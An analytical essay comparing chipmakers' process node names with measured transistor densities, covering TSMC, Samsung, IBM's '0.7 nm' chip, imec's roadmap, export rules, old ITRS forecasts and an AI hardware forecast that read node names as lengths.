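Samsung introduced its "3 nm" process in 2022, using transistors whose gates surround the channel, as in Intel's later RibbonFET. In 2024 the press reported that Samsung had told customers it would rename the second version of this process "2 nm". The reports relied on industry sources, not a public announcement by Samsung.

Published dimensions fit the reports but don't prove them. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) lists 182.75 MTr/mm² for the second "3 nm" version and 206.11 for "2 nm", which makes "2 nm" 1.13 times as dense, where the names imply 2.25 times. It gives the same SRAM cell size, 0.0199 µm², for both. The lower logic figure is for "high-density" cells and the higher one is for "ultra-high-density" cells, so the increase doesn't rule out pure relabeling. Samsung may have added a set of smaller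 cells to much the same process, as Intel did with Intel 3.

A small gain in density does not by itself show relabeling. In the same list, TSMC's "2 nm" process, N2, is only 1.05 times as dense as N3P, a late version of its "3 nm", even though TSMC had replaced the FinFET with a new transistor. TSMC had done something similar when it moved from "20 nm" to "16 nm".

### TSMC's A14

TSMC announced A14 in April 2025 as its next full generation after N2, with production due in 2028. If the names were physical lengths, density would rise by a factor of (2/1.4)², or 2.04. TSMC (2025) promises an increase of "more than 20%" for logic. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, put A14's density at 1.23 times N2's for logic and at least 1.2 times for a whole chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). Shrinking 2 nm to 1.8 nm would raise density 1.23 times, so the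 name matching the logic gain would be A18.

The whole-chip figure refers to an imaginary chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. For that chip to become 1.2 times as dense when its logic becomes 1.23 times as dense, the SRAM and analog half must become about 1.17 times as dense. The SRAM cell may not shrink that much. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) gives the cell's area as below 0.017 µm², against 0.0175 µm² for N2, so TSMC has committed to a reduction of only about 3 percent. Some of the gain may come from the circuits around the memory cells, since TSMC also reports denser SRAM blocks.

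In November 2026 TSMC gave new figures showing that A14 will run 14 percent faster than N2P at the same power, or use 23 percent less power at the same speed, according to Shilov (2026) in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*. N2P is an improved version of N2. TSMC's paper for a December 2026 conference compares A14 with the original N2, and gives 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power. The power saving is smaller in the November figures, but they use a better baseline.

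TSMC's other angstrom names show the same gap between name and density. The first two rows of the table use densities calculated by More Than Moore. The remaining rows use TSMC's own figures, from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Step | Density implied by the name | Density gain |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung "3 nm" (second version) to "2 nm" | 2.25× | 1.13× |
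| TSMC N3P to N2 | 2.25× | 1.05× |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 1.56× | 1.07× to 1.10× |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | 2.04× | 1.20× to 1.23× |
| TSMC A14 to A13 | 1.16× | 1.06× |

A13 is unusual because TSMC shrinks all lengths by the same proportion, to about 97 percent, which leaves about 94 percent of the area (0.97²). Even so, the number in the name falls by about 7 percent, more than twice the 3 percent reduction in length.

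The numbers also mix two product lines. A14 and A13 are mainly for phones and personal computers, while A16 and A12 are for data centers and have backside power wiring, as Intel's 18A does. A16 is N2P with this wiring added. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) put A16's mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026, but TSMC now lists it under 2027. Zhang explained that the process would be ready in 2026 but that customers would not need volume production until 2027.

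Only two of the four processes from A16 in 2027 to A12 in 2029 would be relevant to a customer who makes phone chips, although a chart of the names would make them look like four steps of one technology. TSMC also plans a version of N2 with 2 to 3 percent denser logic, and its name, N2U, only adds a letter.

### IBM's "0.7 nm" chip

IBM develops manufacturing technology that other companies can license, as the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus has done with IBM's "2 nm" process. On June 25, 2026, IBM announced a research chip at "0.7 nm", the first with a name below 1 nm.

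IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes "transistor nodes that are just 0.7 nanometers, or 7 angstroms, wide" and says a red blood cell, at 7,000 nm, is about 10,000 times larger than a node. Both statements treat 0.7 nm as a length. Much further down, IBM explains that 7 angstroms refers to a generation of chips and does not match the width of the metal wires. The press release, IBM (2026), also says that a node is now a generation rather than an exact dimension.

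The physical dimensions are far larger than the names suggest. More Than Moore gives a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm and a cell height of 64 to 72 nm. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* gives a pitch of 16 to 18 nm for the tightest wires.

IBM increased density by stacking transistors. Logic circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, which chipmakers normally place side by side with a gap between them. IBM builds the p-type transistors on one wafer, bonds a thin layer of silicon from a second wafer on top, and makes the n-type transistors in that layer. The upper transistors sit slightly to one side of the lower ones, like bricks in a wall, which leaves room for wires to reach both. The industry calls any stacked pair a complementary FET, or CFET.

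Applying the version of Bohr's formula for one dummy gate to the smallest dimensions gives:

"2 nm": 1.474 / (45 nm × 120 nm) = 273 MTr/mm²

"0.7 nm": 1.474 / (42 nm × 64 nm) = 548 MTr/mm²

Density therefore doubles, consistent with IBM's "nearly twice". The shorter cell contributes a factor of 1.88 and the gate pitch only 1.07. Using the largest dimensions and two dummy gates, More Than Moore calculates 382 MTr/mm² for the new chip. IBM's headline claim is nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip "the size of a fingernail", and it told More Than Moore that this meant about 150 mm². That would be about 667 MTr/mm², which is above the formula's best case.

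If the names were lengths, going from "2 nm" to "0.7 nm" would increase density by (2/0.7)², or 8.2 times, which is about three doublings, but IBM achieved only one. A single doubling would correspond to the name "1.4 nm", but IBM's roadmap uses "1.4 nm" and "1 nm" for generations that still place their transistors side by side. The "0.7" indicates the technology's place in the expected order of generations.

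IBM has demonstrated a working inverter, a basic circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, but expects production of the technology in five years at the earliest. It projects that the technology will be 50 percent faster or 70 percent more energy efficient than "2 nm".

### From 1,500 to 9,000 trillion operations

IBM also wrote that popular AI chips perform about 1,500 trillion operations per second, and that its researchers estimate a "0.7 nm" chip could reach around 9,000 trillion. It did not name the chip behind the first figure, give the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number) or explain the calculation.

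The density and speed gains that IBM reports account for only half of the increase, because twice as many transistors, each working 50 percent faster, would do three times as much work. The remaining factor of two could have several sources.

| Assumption | Increase in operations per second |
|---|---|
| Twice the transistors, same speed | 2× |
| Twice the transistors, 50 percent faster | 3× |
| The same, with half as many bits per number and twice the operations | 6× |
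| Four times the transistors, 50 percent faster | 6× |

The last row would apply if the existing chip used TSMC's "5 nm" process, since 548 MTr/mm² is 4.0 times the 137.6 that Angstronomics calculated for that process. This may be close to what IBM did, because its baseline was "today's" AI chips rather than its own "2 nm" technology. If so, much of the factor of six would come from generations that other companies had already developed. Nothing in IBM's announcement confirms this explanation or rules out a change of number format.

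Power is also a problem, because IBM's 50 percent speed gain assumes that each circuit uses the same power as before, so a chip with twice as many circuits would use twice as much. To do six times the work without using more power, a chip would need to use a sixth of the energy per operation. Neither of IBM's energy figures reaches that, and the two conflict. IBM promises 70 percent greater efficiency in its press release, or 1.7 times as many operations for the same energy, but 70 percent less energy in *What is a nanostack?*, which would mean 3.3 times as many. Both figures are relative to "2 nm", so the gain over an older chip would be larger, but IBM does not say by how much.

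IBM then suggested that training a leading AI model could take a couple of weeks instead of about three months. This estimate divides three months by six, which assumes that the rest of the system speeds up as much as the arithmetic. But Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes the supply of data from memory as the main bottleneck in AI chips. IBM expects SRAM cells to take up 40 percent less area, which would fit 1.67 times as much memory in the same space, well short of the sixfold gain in arithmetic.

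### Counting atoms

IBM's 0.7 nm name drew criticism within a day. A post on X pointed out that the chip had no printed features smaller than 1 nm and called the naming "highly misleading". Elon Musk, whose Terafab project is meant to produce AI chips on a huge scale, agreed and proposed naming each process after the number of atoms across its smallest feature (Zafar, 2026, *Elon Musk Calls IBM's 0.7-nanometer Chip Naming Misleading*). The trade newspaper DigiTimes also covered the dispute (Liang, 2026, *IBM's 0.7nm chip claim revives debate over semiconductor node naming*).

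Musk's proposal would make the name a measurement again, which a laboratory could check with an electron microscope. But the industry would first have to agree on what counts as a feature. The thinnest parts of a transistor are layers that machines deposit rather than print, and a company can make a layer thinner without fitting more transistors on the chip. The same thing happened with gate length in the 1990s.

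An atom count would also not show what was new about IBM's chip, which has twice the density of an ordinary "2 nm" chip. IBM published an image labeled "15 rows of Si atoms". More Than Moore gives about 15 atoms, or 5 nm, as a typical thickness for the silicon sheets in the "2 nm" transistors now in production, so both chips could be called "15 atoms".

Transistor density captures stacking if companies agree on what to count. Huawei reports 238 MTr/mm² for its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, a rise of 53.5 percent, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). This would put it slightly above TSMC's N2, at 236. But Huawei stacks layers of logic and counts the transistors in all of them over the same area. More Than Moore rejects this method because it would let a company bond five ordinary chips together and claim five times the density. It accepts IBM's figure because IBM builds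 the second layer of transistors into the first and connects them within each cell.

Huawei also uses a different formula. More Than Moore's results for it match a count of two transistors in each area one gate pitch wide and one cell height tall, which would raise the figure for IBM's chip from 548 to 744 MTr/mm². Density figures given without their formulas can therefore be almost as hard to compare as node names.

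### imec's roadmap to 0.3 nm

In May 2026 imec published a roadmap that extends to A3, or "0.3 nm", in 2038 and A2, or "0.2 nm", around 2041. If 1 nm is about five silicon atoms wide, 0.2 nm is about the width of one. The roadmap lists the gate pitch and cell height beside each name, and multiplying the two gives the cell area per gate. The dimensions in the table come from Always Be Curious and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

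| Name | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 | Density implied by the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 | 16 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 | 44 |

The row for A14 agrees with TSMC's own figures. From N2 to A3, density would rise by a factor of 3.2 in 12 years, doubling about every seven years. The actual gain might be larger, because imec also plans to stack whole layers of logic and memory, which this calculation leaves out.

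Most of the improvement comes from shorter cells. The gate pitch stays at 42 nm at A10 (around 2030), A7 and A5. The tightest metal pitch falls from 22 nm at N2 to between 12 and 16 nm at A3. Cells also shrink from six tracks at N2 to three once the transistors are stacked.

The smallest dimensions of IBM's "0.7 nm" chip, a 42 nm gate pitch and a 64 nm cell height, are the ones imec assigns to its "0.5 nm" generation, A5, not its "0.7 nm" generation, A7. The transistors may differ too. In mid-2026 imec expected stacked transistors to arrive with A7 around 2033, but in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, predicted they would enter commercial use in 2036, with A5. On that schedule, other companies' "0.7 nm" chips would still have their transistors side by side. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* notes that the options for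 A7 are becoming more diverse, so the industry has not yet settled on what the generation will contain, even though it already has a name.

The dates for these names also change. An earlier imec roadmap, described in Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, scheduled "0.2 nm" for 2036, five years earlier than the current roadmap does.

### Node names in export rules

A company can rename a process whenever it likes, which causes problems if a law relies on the name. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to factories in China that produce advanced chips. For logic chips, the Commerce Department's rules cover production at a "technology node" of 16/14 nm or less, or with any transistor that is not flat, such as a FinFET. The figure 16/14 covers the generation that TSMC sold as "16 nm" and other companies sold as "14 nm". The rules define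 "technology node" by the industry label in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which prints that label in quotation marks.

An inspector could not find this threshold by measuring a chip, because TSMC's "16 nm" and "20 nm" processes have the same metal half-pitch, 32 nm. If the rule used only the name, a factory could try to escape it by calling its process "17 nm". The test for transistor shape prevents this, because fins are visible in a cross-section whatever the company calls the process. It also distinguishes TSMC's two processes, since the transistor shape changed between them. The rule still relies on the name for flat transistors.

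For DRAM, the 2022 rules used a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. This was closer to a measurement, but half-pitch alone does not determine how much memory fits on a chip. In December 2024 the department replaced the half-pitch test, and a DRAM chip now counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 µm² or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

The area limit is close to the old threshold in another form. A standard DRAM cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch:

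6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm²

The two rules give different results when a manufacturer changes the cell layout. A more compact cell, with an area of only four times the square of the half-pitch, would measure 1,600 nm² at a half-pitch of 20 nm. That cell would hold more memory in the same area than a standard cell at 18 nm, and the new rule covers it although the old rule would not have.

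The density test covers the whole chip, including the circuits that read and write the cells. At 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter, each bit has about 3,470 nm² of chip area, and a cell at the area limit fills 55 percent of that.

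## Old forecasts scored by name and by measurement

If process names hid a slowdown, an old forecast should look accurate when compared with the names and too optimistic when compared with the chips' measured sizes. The ITRS roadmaps of 2003 and 2013 can be tested this way because both gave targets in nanometers up to 15 years ahead, and chips from two of the target years, 2018 and 2025, are now on sale.

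### The 2003 forecast for 2018

In 2003 the ITRS projected that by 2018 the half-pitch would be 21 nm for processor wiring and 18 nm for DRAM, and the finished gate of a fast processor would be 7 nm long.

TSMC began volume production of its "7 nm" process in 2018. The tightest wires in that process have a pitch of 40 nm, or a half-pitch of 20 nm, which is within 5 percent of the forecast. The IRDS later listed the gate length of the "7 nm" generation as 20 nm, nearly three times the forecast. It also listed 18 nm as the generation's smallest half-pitch for DRAM and processor wiring. That matches the memory forecast, but the figure comes from a roadmap table rather than from measurements of a chip.

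A reader who took the process name for the gate length would have marked the accurate forecasts wrong and the inaccurate ones right. The ITRS roadmap had forecast 7 nm gates for 2018, and "7 nm" chips were on sale that year. The numbers matched by coincidence. ITRS reached 7 nm by projecting 15 years of shrinkage from the 45 nm gates of 2003, while TSMC's "7 nm" is 0.7 times its previous process name, "10 nm". If TSMC had named the process after its half-pitch, as ITRS once named nodes, it would have been called "20 nm".

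Earlier chips show when the gate forecast failed. The table compares the 2003 targets with processes that were in production in each year.

| Year | Process | Half-pitch forecast (nm) | Actual half-pitch (nm) | Gate length forecast (nm) | Actual gate length (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Intel "65 nm" | 95 | 105 | 32 | 32 to 35 |
| 2012 | Intel "22 nm" | 42 | 40 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| 2018 | TSMC "7 nm" | 21 | 20 | 7 | About 20 |

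The gate-length forecast was still accurate in 2005. ITRS then expected gates to shrink to 0.7 times their length every three years, but they didn't shrink that fast because very short gates leaked too much current. Chipmakers improved the transistor in other ways, which made gate length less important. According to EDACafe, ITRS had predicted these improvements (strained silicon, the new gate insulator and the FinFET) as early as 1998.

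The 2003 edition also forecast areas. It put the six-transistor SRAM cell of 2018 at 0.032 µm². The table describes this as an area "w/overhead", meaning that it includes surrounding circuits, but the arithmetic shows that it is the bare cell:

101.7 × (18 nm)² = 32,951 nm², or about 0.033 µm²

TSMC's "7 nm" cell was smaller, at 0.027 µm², and Intel's "10 nm" cell was 0.0312 µm².

ITRS forecast 19.6 MTr/mm² for logic, while TSMC's "7 nm" process reached 90.6 by Bohr's formula. Most of that gap comes from different ways of counting. ITRS assumed that gates would fill only half of the logic area, while Bohr's formula counts the cells alone. The forecast for a four-transistor gate by itself was 0.104 µm². TSMC's smallest NAND cell took up 0.055 µm², and the version in its taller, faster cells took up 0.077 µm². Logic was still 1.3 to 1.9 times as dense as ITRS had expected, because designers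 improved the cell layout, which ITRS had assumed would hardly improve.

### A slowdown announced in advance

These forecasts were accurate partly because ITRS had already allowed for a slowdown. Its 2003 edition projected that, until 2018, each shrink to 0.7 times the previous size would take three years, up from two in the late 1990s. Its logic density target rose from 0.61 MTr/mm² in 2003 to 19.6 MTr/mm² in 2018, or five doublings in 15 years.

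The pitches followed that schedule closely. Intel's "90 nm" process of 2003 had a gate pitch of 310 nm, and logic chips then had a metal pitch between 220 and 240 nm. TSMC's "7 nm" process has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a metal pitch of 40 nm. The product of the two pitches fell by a factor of 30 to 33, halving every three years.

The names implied a faster schedule. If they were lengths, going from "90 nm" to "7 nm" would multiply density by (90/7)², or 165, which is 7.4 doublings in 15 years, or one every two years. Anyone who read the names as lengths would therefore have missed a slowdown. But the industry had published the slower schedule in its 2003 roadmap, and a reader could have used it to predict the wiring of 2018 almost exactly.

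### The 2013 forecast for 2025

ITRS's 2013 edition is a harder test because it also forecast the name. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) gives the label "1.8" for 2025, "for alignment purposes only". For the same year, it forecasts a half-pitch of 10 nm for both logic and DRAM, a gate length of 7 nm and an SRAM cell area of 0.0060 µm².

The gate pitch and cell height behind these areas come from a companion chapter, ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013). It set the gate pitch at three times the half-pitch and made a NAND cell three gate pitches wide and nine metal pitches high. A half-pitch of 10 nm therefore gives a gate pitch of 30 nm and a cell height of 180 nm.

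TSMC and Intel both reached volume production of a new generation in late 2025.

| Quantity | ITRS forecast for 2025 | TSMC "2 nm" | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "1.8" | "2 nm" | 18A, or "1.8 nm" |
| Metal half-pitch (nm) | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 30 | 48 | 50 |
| Cell height (nm) | 180 | 130 | 160 |
| NAND cell area (µm²) | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| SRAM cell area (µm²) | 0.0060 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

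The name is the most accurate forecast in the table. ITRS predicted "1.8" twelve years ahead, and Intel sold a process called 18A in the right year. This was easy to predict because the roadmap's labels are multiplied by 0.7 every two years, and Intel chose its names in much the same way.

The SRAM cell forecast was the least accurate, since the real cell is 3.5 times as large as predicted. TSMC's half-pitch is close to the forecast if it is 11 nm, which is imec's figure for the "2 nm" generation, but other published values go up to 13 nm. Intel's half-pitch differs from the forecast by 60 percent. Neither company has published a gate length, but IBM's "2 nm" research chip of 2021 had 12 nm gates. By then, ITRS had forecast 7 nm gates twice, first for 2018 and then for 2025.

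TSMC's NAND cell is almost exactly the forecast size, but only because two errors cancel. It is much wider than ITRS expected, since the gate pitch hardly shrank, but much shorter. The forecast is also slightly uncertain, because the roadmap's own figure for gates per square millimeter implies an area of 0.0156 µm² instead of 0.018. Against that smaller area, TSMC's cell would be 20 percent too large.

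TSMC's progress against the 2013 roadmap was uneven, which a chart of process names would not show. In 2018 its NAND cell measured 0.055 µm², smaller than the roadmap's targets of 0.099 µm² for 2017 and 0.062 µm² for 2019, but by 2025 TSMC was no longer ahead of schedule.

ITRS openly showed the difference between names and dimensions. From 2013 to 2025, its node labels go from "16/14" to "1.8". If those labels were lengths, density would rise at least 60-fold. In the next row, the half-pitch falls from 40 to 10 nm, enough for a 16-fold gain in density.

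### TSMC from "7 nm" to "2 nm"

TSMC's processes form the clearest series because the company kept one naming style and released each generation roughly on time. The "3 nm" row describes N3E, the version meant for most customers.

| Name | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Logic density (MTr/mm²) | SRAM cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" | 2018 | 57 | 40 | 90.6 | 0.027 |
| "5 nm" | 2020 | 51 | 28 | 137.6 | 0.021 |
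| "3 nm" | 2023 | 48 | 23 | 215 | 0.021 |
| "2 nm" | 2025 | 48 | 22 | 236 | 0.021 |

The densities become less certain further down the table. Angstronomics measured the "5 nm" cells but estimated the "3 nm" density from TSMC's advertised gain. Nenni's *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, a SemiWiki forum discussion, includes cell dimensions that give the same 215 for "3 nm" and about 237 for "2 nm". TSMC's own paper on "2 nm" contains no pitches or SRAM cell size, as Jones (2025) complains in *IEDM 2025*.

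If the names were lengths, density would have risen by a factor of (7/2)², or 12.25. The table below compares that with three measures of the actual gain.

| Step | Implied by the name | From the two pitches | Logic density | SRAM cells per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" to "5 nm" | 1.96× | 1.60× | 1.52× | 1.29× |
| "5 nm" to "3 nm" | 2.78× | 1.29× | 1.56× | 1.00× |
| "3 nm" to "2 nm" | 2.25× | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.00× |
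| "7 nm" to "2 nm" | 12.25× | 2.2× | 2.6× | 1.3× |

The IRDS projected somewhat tighter pitches, 60 and 40 nm for "7 nm" and 45 and 20 nm for "2 nm", which give a 2.7-fold gain in logic density. In every version of the calculation, the names exaggerate the gain by a factor of more than four.

The pitches and the logic density give different results because cell height does not always shrink in proportion to the metal pitch. At "5 nm" TSMC made its tightest wires 30 percent finer but its cells only 12.5 percent shorter. According to Angstronomics, TSMC used the finer wires to run five signal lines through each cell instead of four. It also adopted a new way of separating neighboring cells, which saved width but needed extra height for more contacts.

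At "3 nm", by contrast, the pitches changed little, but the average cell height fell from 210 to 143 nm. Part of the reduction came from removing fins. The densest "5 nm" cells have two fins per transistor, while the densest "3 nm" design alternates rows of two-fin and one-fin cells. According to the forum's figures, the density would be 182 instead of 215 with two fins in every row. The denser design is somewhat slower.

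Over the whole series, shorter cells raised logic density by a factor of 1.85. The smaller gate pitch contributed a factor of 1.19. Removing one of the two dummy gates between cells contributed another factor of 1.19, but TSMC can make that change only once.

### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

TSMC's SRAM cell shrank by 22 percent between "7 nm" and "5 nm", and is the same size at "2 nm" as at "5 nm". The first version of "3 nm" reduced it by 5 percent, to 0.0199 µm², which Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* contrasts with a gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times for logic. According to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, that version also had a gate pitch 6 nm smaller than at "5 nm". Some layers needed several exposures, even with the newest printing machines. To save money, TSMC went back to single exposures on some of these layers in N3E, a later version of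 "3 nm", and the cell returned to 0.021 µm².

SRAM cells stopped shrinking suddenly. The 2013 roadmap set targets of 0.024 µm² for 2019 and 0.015 µm² for 2021, so TSMC's 0.021 µm² cell in 2020 was nearly on schedule. By 2025 the target had fallen to 0.0060 µm², but TSMC's cell was still 0.021 µm².

ITRS missed this because it always set the area of an SRAM cell at 60 times the square of the half-pitch, while real cells stopped shrinking in proportion to the wiring. Angstronomics argues that the layout improvements that made logic denser do nothing for SRAM or analog circuits.

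TSMC still stored more bits in the same area. It advertised about 38 megabits per square millimeter for "2 nm" in the abstract of its 2024 paper, and TSMC's research list, *Memory*, reports a 10 percent gain over the previous generation with a cell of 0.021 µm². The gain came from the circuits around the cells. Each column of cells shares a wire, the bitline, that carries bits in and out. According to LaPedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, the new transistors leak less for the current they deliver, so TSMC could attach up to twice as many cells to a bitline and needed fewer circuits to serve them.

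Jones calculates that the cells filled 67.5 percent of such a memory block at "7 nm". At "2 nm", each square millimetre holds 38.1 megabits in cells of 0.021 µm², so the cells fill 80 percent of the area. This source of improvement is limited too, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a smaller figure for the "2 nm" cell, 0.0175 µm², and describes the result as a major breakthrough. Cells of that size would fill 67 percent of the block, almost the same share as at "7 nm", so the figure may come from a calculation that assumed a constant share. Jones warns that the share changes from one generation to the next. The choice of figure also affects the shrink calculated for the next generation, because the cell planned for TSMC's A14 is at least 19 percent smaller than 0.021 µm² and at least 3 percent smaller than 0.0175 µm².

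The stalled cell matters more as logic shrinks around it. Take a "5 nm" chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, the mix that TSMC uses for its whole-chip figures. Moving it to N3E reduces the logic from 50 to 32 percent of the old area and leaves the rest alone:

32 + 30 + 20 = 82 percent of the old area

The chip becomes 1.22 times as dense, not 1.56 times, and SRAM now takes up 37 percent of it. Bits&Chips warned that this could raise chip prices and noted that AI processors use especially large amounts of SRAM.

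### How long density takes to double

A density gain over a number of years gives a doubling time:

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(gain)

For TSMC's logic density from 2018 to 2025, the doubling time is 7 × ln 2 / ln 2.6, or about 5.1 years. Calculating it from the process names over the same period gives 1.9 years, which would put Moore's law slightly ahead of schedule.

| Basis | Period | Doubling time (years) |
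|---|---|---|
| TSMC's names read as lengths | 2018–2025 | 1.9 |
| Kahng's 1.6 times per generation, if each took two years | 2007–2013 | 2.9 |
| TSMC's advertised density gains | 2018–2025 | 3.8 to 4.3 |
| TSMC's logic, with TechInsights' estimate for "2 nm" | 2018–2025 | 3.9 |
| Intel's logic, "14 nm" to 18A | 2014–2025 | 4.8 to 5.4 |
| TSMC's logic by Bohr's formula | 2018–2025 | 5.1 |
| TSMC's SRAM cell | 2018–2025 | 19 |

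Much of the disagreement about TSMC comes from the last generation. TechInsights estimates 313 MTr/mm² for "2 nm", according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. That is a third more than Bohr's formula gives. TechInsights may be assuming a denser set of cells than chipmakers use today, as suggested in the SemiWiki discussion.

TSMC's own figures suggest something in between. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* lists a density gain of 1.15 times over N3E for the mixed chip. If SRAM blocks became 1.1 times as dense and analog circuits did not shrink, logic must have become 1.26 times as dense, more than the formula's 1.10. That would put the doubling time since 2018 at 4.4 years. Advertised gains need caution, however, because TSMC calculates them from an Arm processor core whose area depends on the designer's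 target speed. At "5 nm", TSMC advertised a gain of between 1.7 and 1.84 times, but Angstronomics measured 1.52.

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, writes that density now takes more than three years to double. The paper shows its density data only as a chart, so a reader cannot check which chips it includes or over what period it measured the three years. Its main proposal is a curve that bends gradually away from steady doubling:

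log of density = a × t / ln t + b

Here t is the number of years since 1943, and a and b are constants that Zhang fitted but does not report.

The formula describes a milder slowdown than the text does. The slope of t / ln t is (ln t − 1) / (ln t)², which is 0.205 in 1975 and 0.176 in 2022, so the doubling time rises by only 16 percent, whatever the constants. If it was two years in 1975, it would be 2.3 years in 2022, rather than more than three. The measured slowdown is also less smooth than the curve, since the three-year pace held until about 2018 and then slowed to four or five years.

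Some economists have found that transistor counts sometimes grew faster than Moore's law. Zhang calls this an illusion, because chips have become larger and some products put several pieces of silicon in one package. He is right about density, but Moore's own forecasts included growth in chip size, so transistor counts are closer to the original law than density is.

Moore originally asked about cost, and by that measure "2 nm" might be worse than "3 nm". TSMC's reported price is $30,000 per "2 nm" wafer, compared with less than $20,000 for "3 nm". Because "2 nm" is only 1.15 times as dense, each transistor would cost at least 30 percent more at those prices. Jones expects the actual price to be lower than reported.

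### Who could have been misled

Chip designers had little reason to rely on the names, since the foundry gives them a design kit, but engineers elsewhere in the industry had less information. Published tables overstated the density of TSMC's "5 nm" process at 171 million transistors per square millimeter, and ASML later showed a figure of more than 180 million. Apple's A14, the first "5 nm" chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 million per square millimeter, which already suggested that these figures were too high. Reformers wanted to replace the names with density, the same measure that was overstated here.

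Investors were more exposed to errors. Angstronomics found investor presentations that put the transistor density of a foundry "3 nm" process at 300 MTr/mm², about 40 percent too high. Investors could not easily correct such errors from TSMC's conference papers. Jones copied a power efficiency chart from the "2 nm" paper into a spreadsheet and found that it showed a 55 percent improvement over "3 nm", although TSMC had announced 30 percent. The final version of the paper did not include the chart.

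Phone buyers see only the process name. In September 2026 Apple advertised the A20 Pro as built with the latest 2-nanometer technology, though coverage such as Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* explained that "2 nm" does not refer to a measurement of any part of the transistor.

Officials have used process names in both rules and targets. The American export rules also test the shape of the transistor, which partly protects them against renaming. In a 2020 declaration, by contrast, seventeen European Union countries set out to develop processes down to "2 nm", with up to €145 billion in funds for their chip industries. A chipmaker could meet such a target by choosing a name, so a government that wants a certain capability would do better to specify density, speed or energy per operation.

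Process names could mislead forecasters most, because forecasters often need one number per year over several decades and the names provide one. Someone who scored the 2003 roadmap by name would have put the most trust in its gate length forecast, the one that failed. Extending the trend in TSMC's names from 2018 to 2025 for another seven years would imply a 12-fold increase in density by 2032, but imec's roadmap projects only 2.4 times the density of "2 nm" by 2035 or 2036.

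## AI computing power counted in changing units

One AI forecast treated process names as lengths. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *Predicting GPU Performance* in 2022 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The paper estimates when graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, will stop getting faster. The estimate depends on how small a transistor can get, but the paper uses process names as transistor sizes.

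### A forecast that stops at 0.7 nm

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted performance to the number of cores, the units on a chip that calculate in parallel, and to "process size":

log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Halving the process size makes a GPU about 1.3 times as fast if the number of cores stays the same. The model extends the past trend in process size until the size reaches a physical limit. Because nobody knows the exact limit, the model draws it from a range with a median of 1.5 nm, chosen to reflect a hard boundary at 0.7 nm. Once GPUs reach the limit, only adding cores can make them faster. In the median forecast, the best GPUs reach the size limit around 2030 and stop improving around 2033, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

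The model's sequence of process names stops at 0.7 nm, the fin width of a laboratory transistor from 2020. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process names differed from physical widths and wrote that process size "seems to be a made-up term". They kept it because it correlated strongly with the smaller of gate length and fin width.

That correlation is weak support, since any two quantities that fall over time will correlate, even if one falls much faster. Intel's "22 nm" fins were 8 nm wide, and the silicon sheets in "2 nm" transistors are about 5 nm thick. The number in the name fell by a factor of 11, while the thinnest part of the channel shrank by a factor of about 1.6.

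The forecast's own data show a similar gap. The number of transistors on a GPU doubled every 2.68 years, a 13-fold increase over a decade, while the area of the average chip doubled. Density therefore rose about 6.6-fold. Process size halved every 4.76 years, which would imply an 18-fold gain in density over the decade if process size were a physical length.

These errors push the forecast in opposite directions. Chip features will not be near the size of an atom when process names reach 0.7 nm, so progress could continue past the predicted date. But each new name now brings a smaller density gain than it did in the years used for the fit, so the gains before that date could be smaller than predicted. The general expectation of a slowdown may still be right, since imec's roadmap also points to one.

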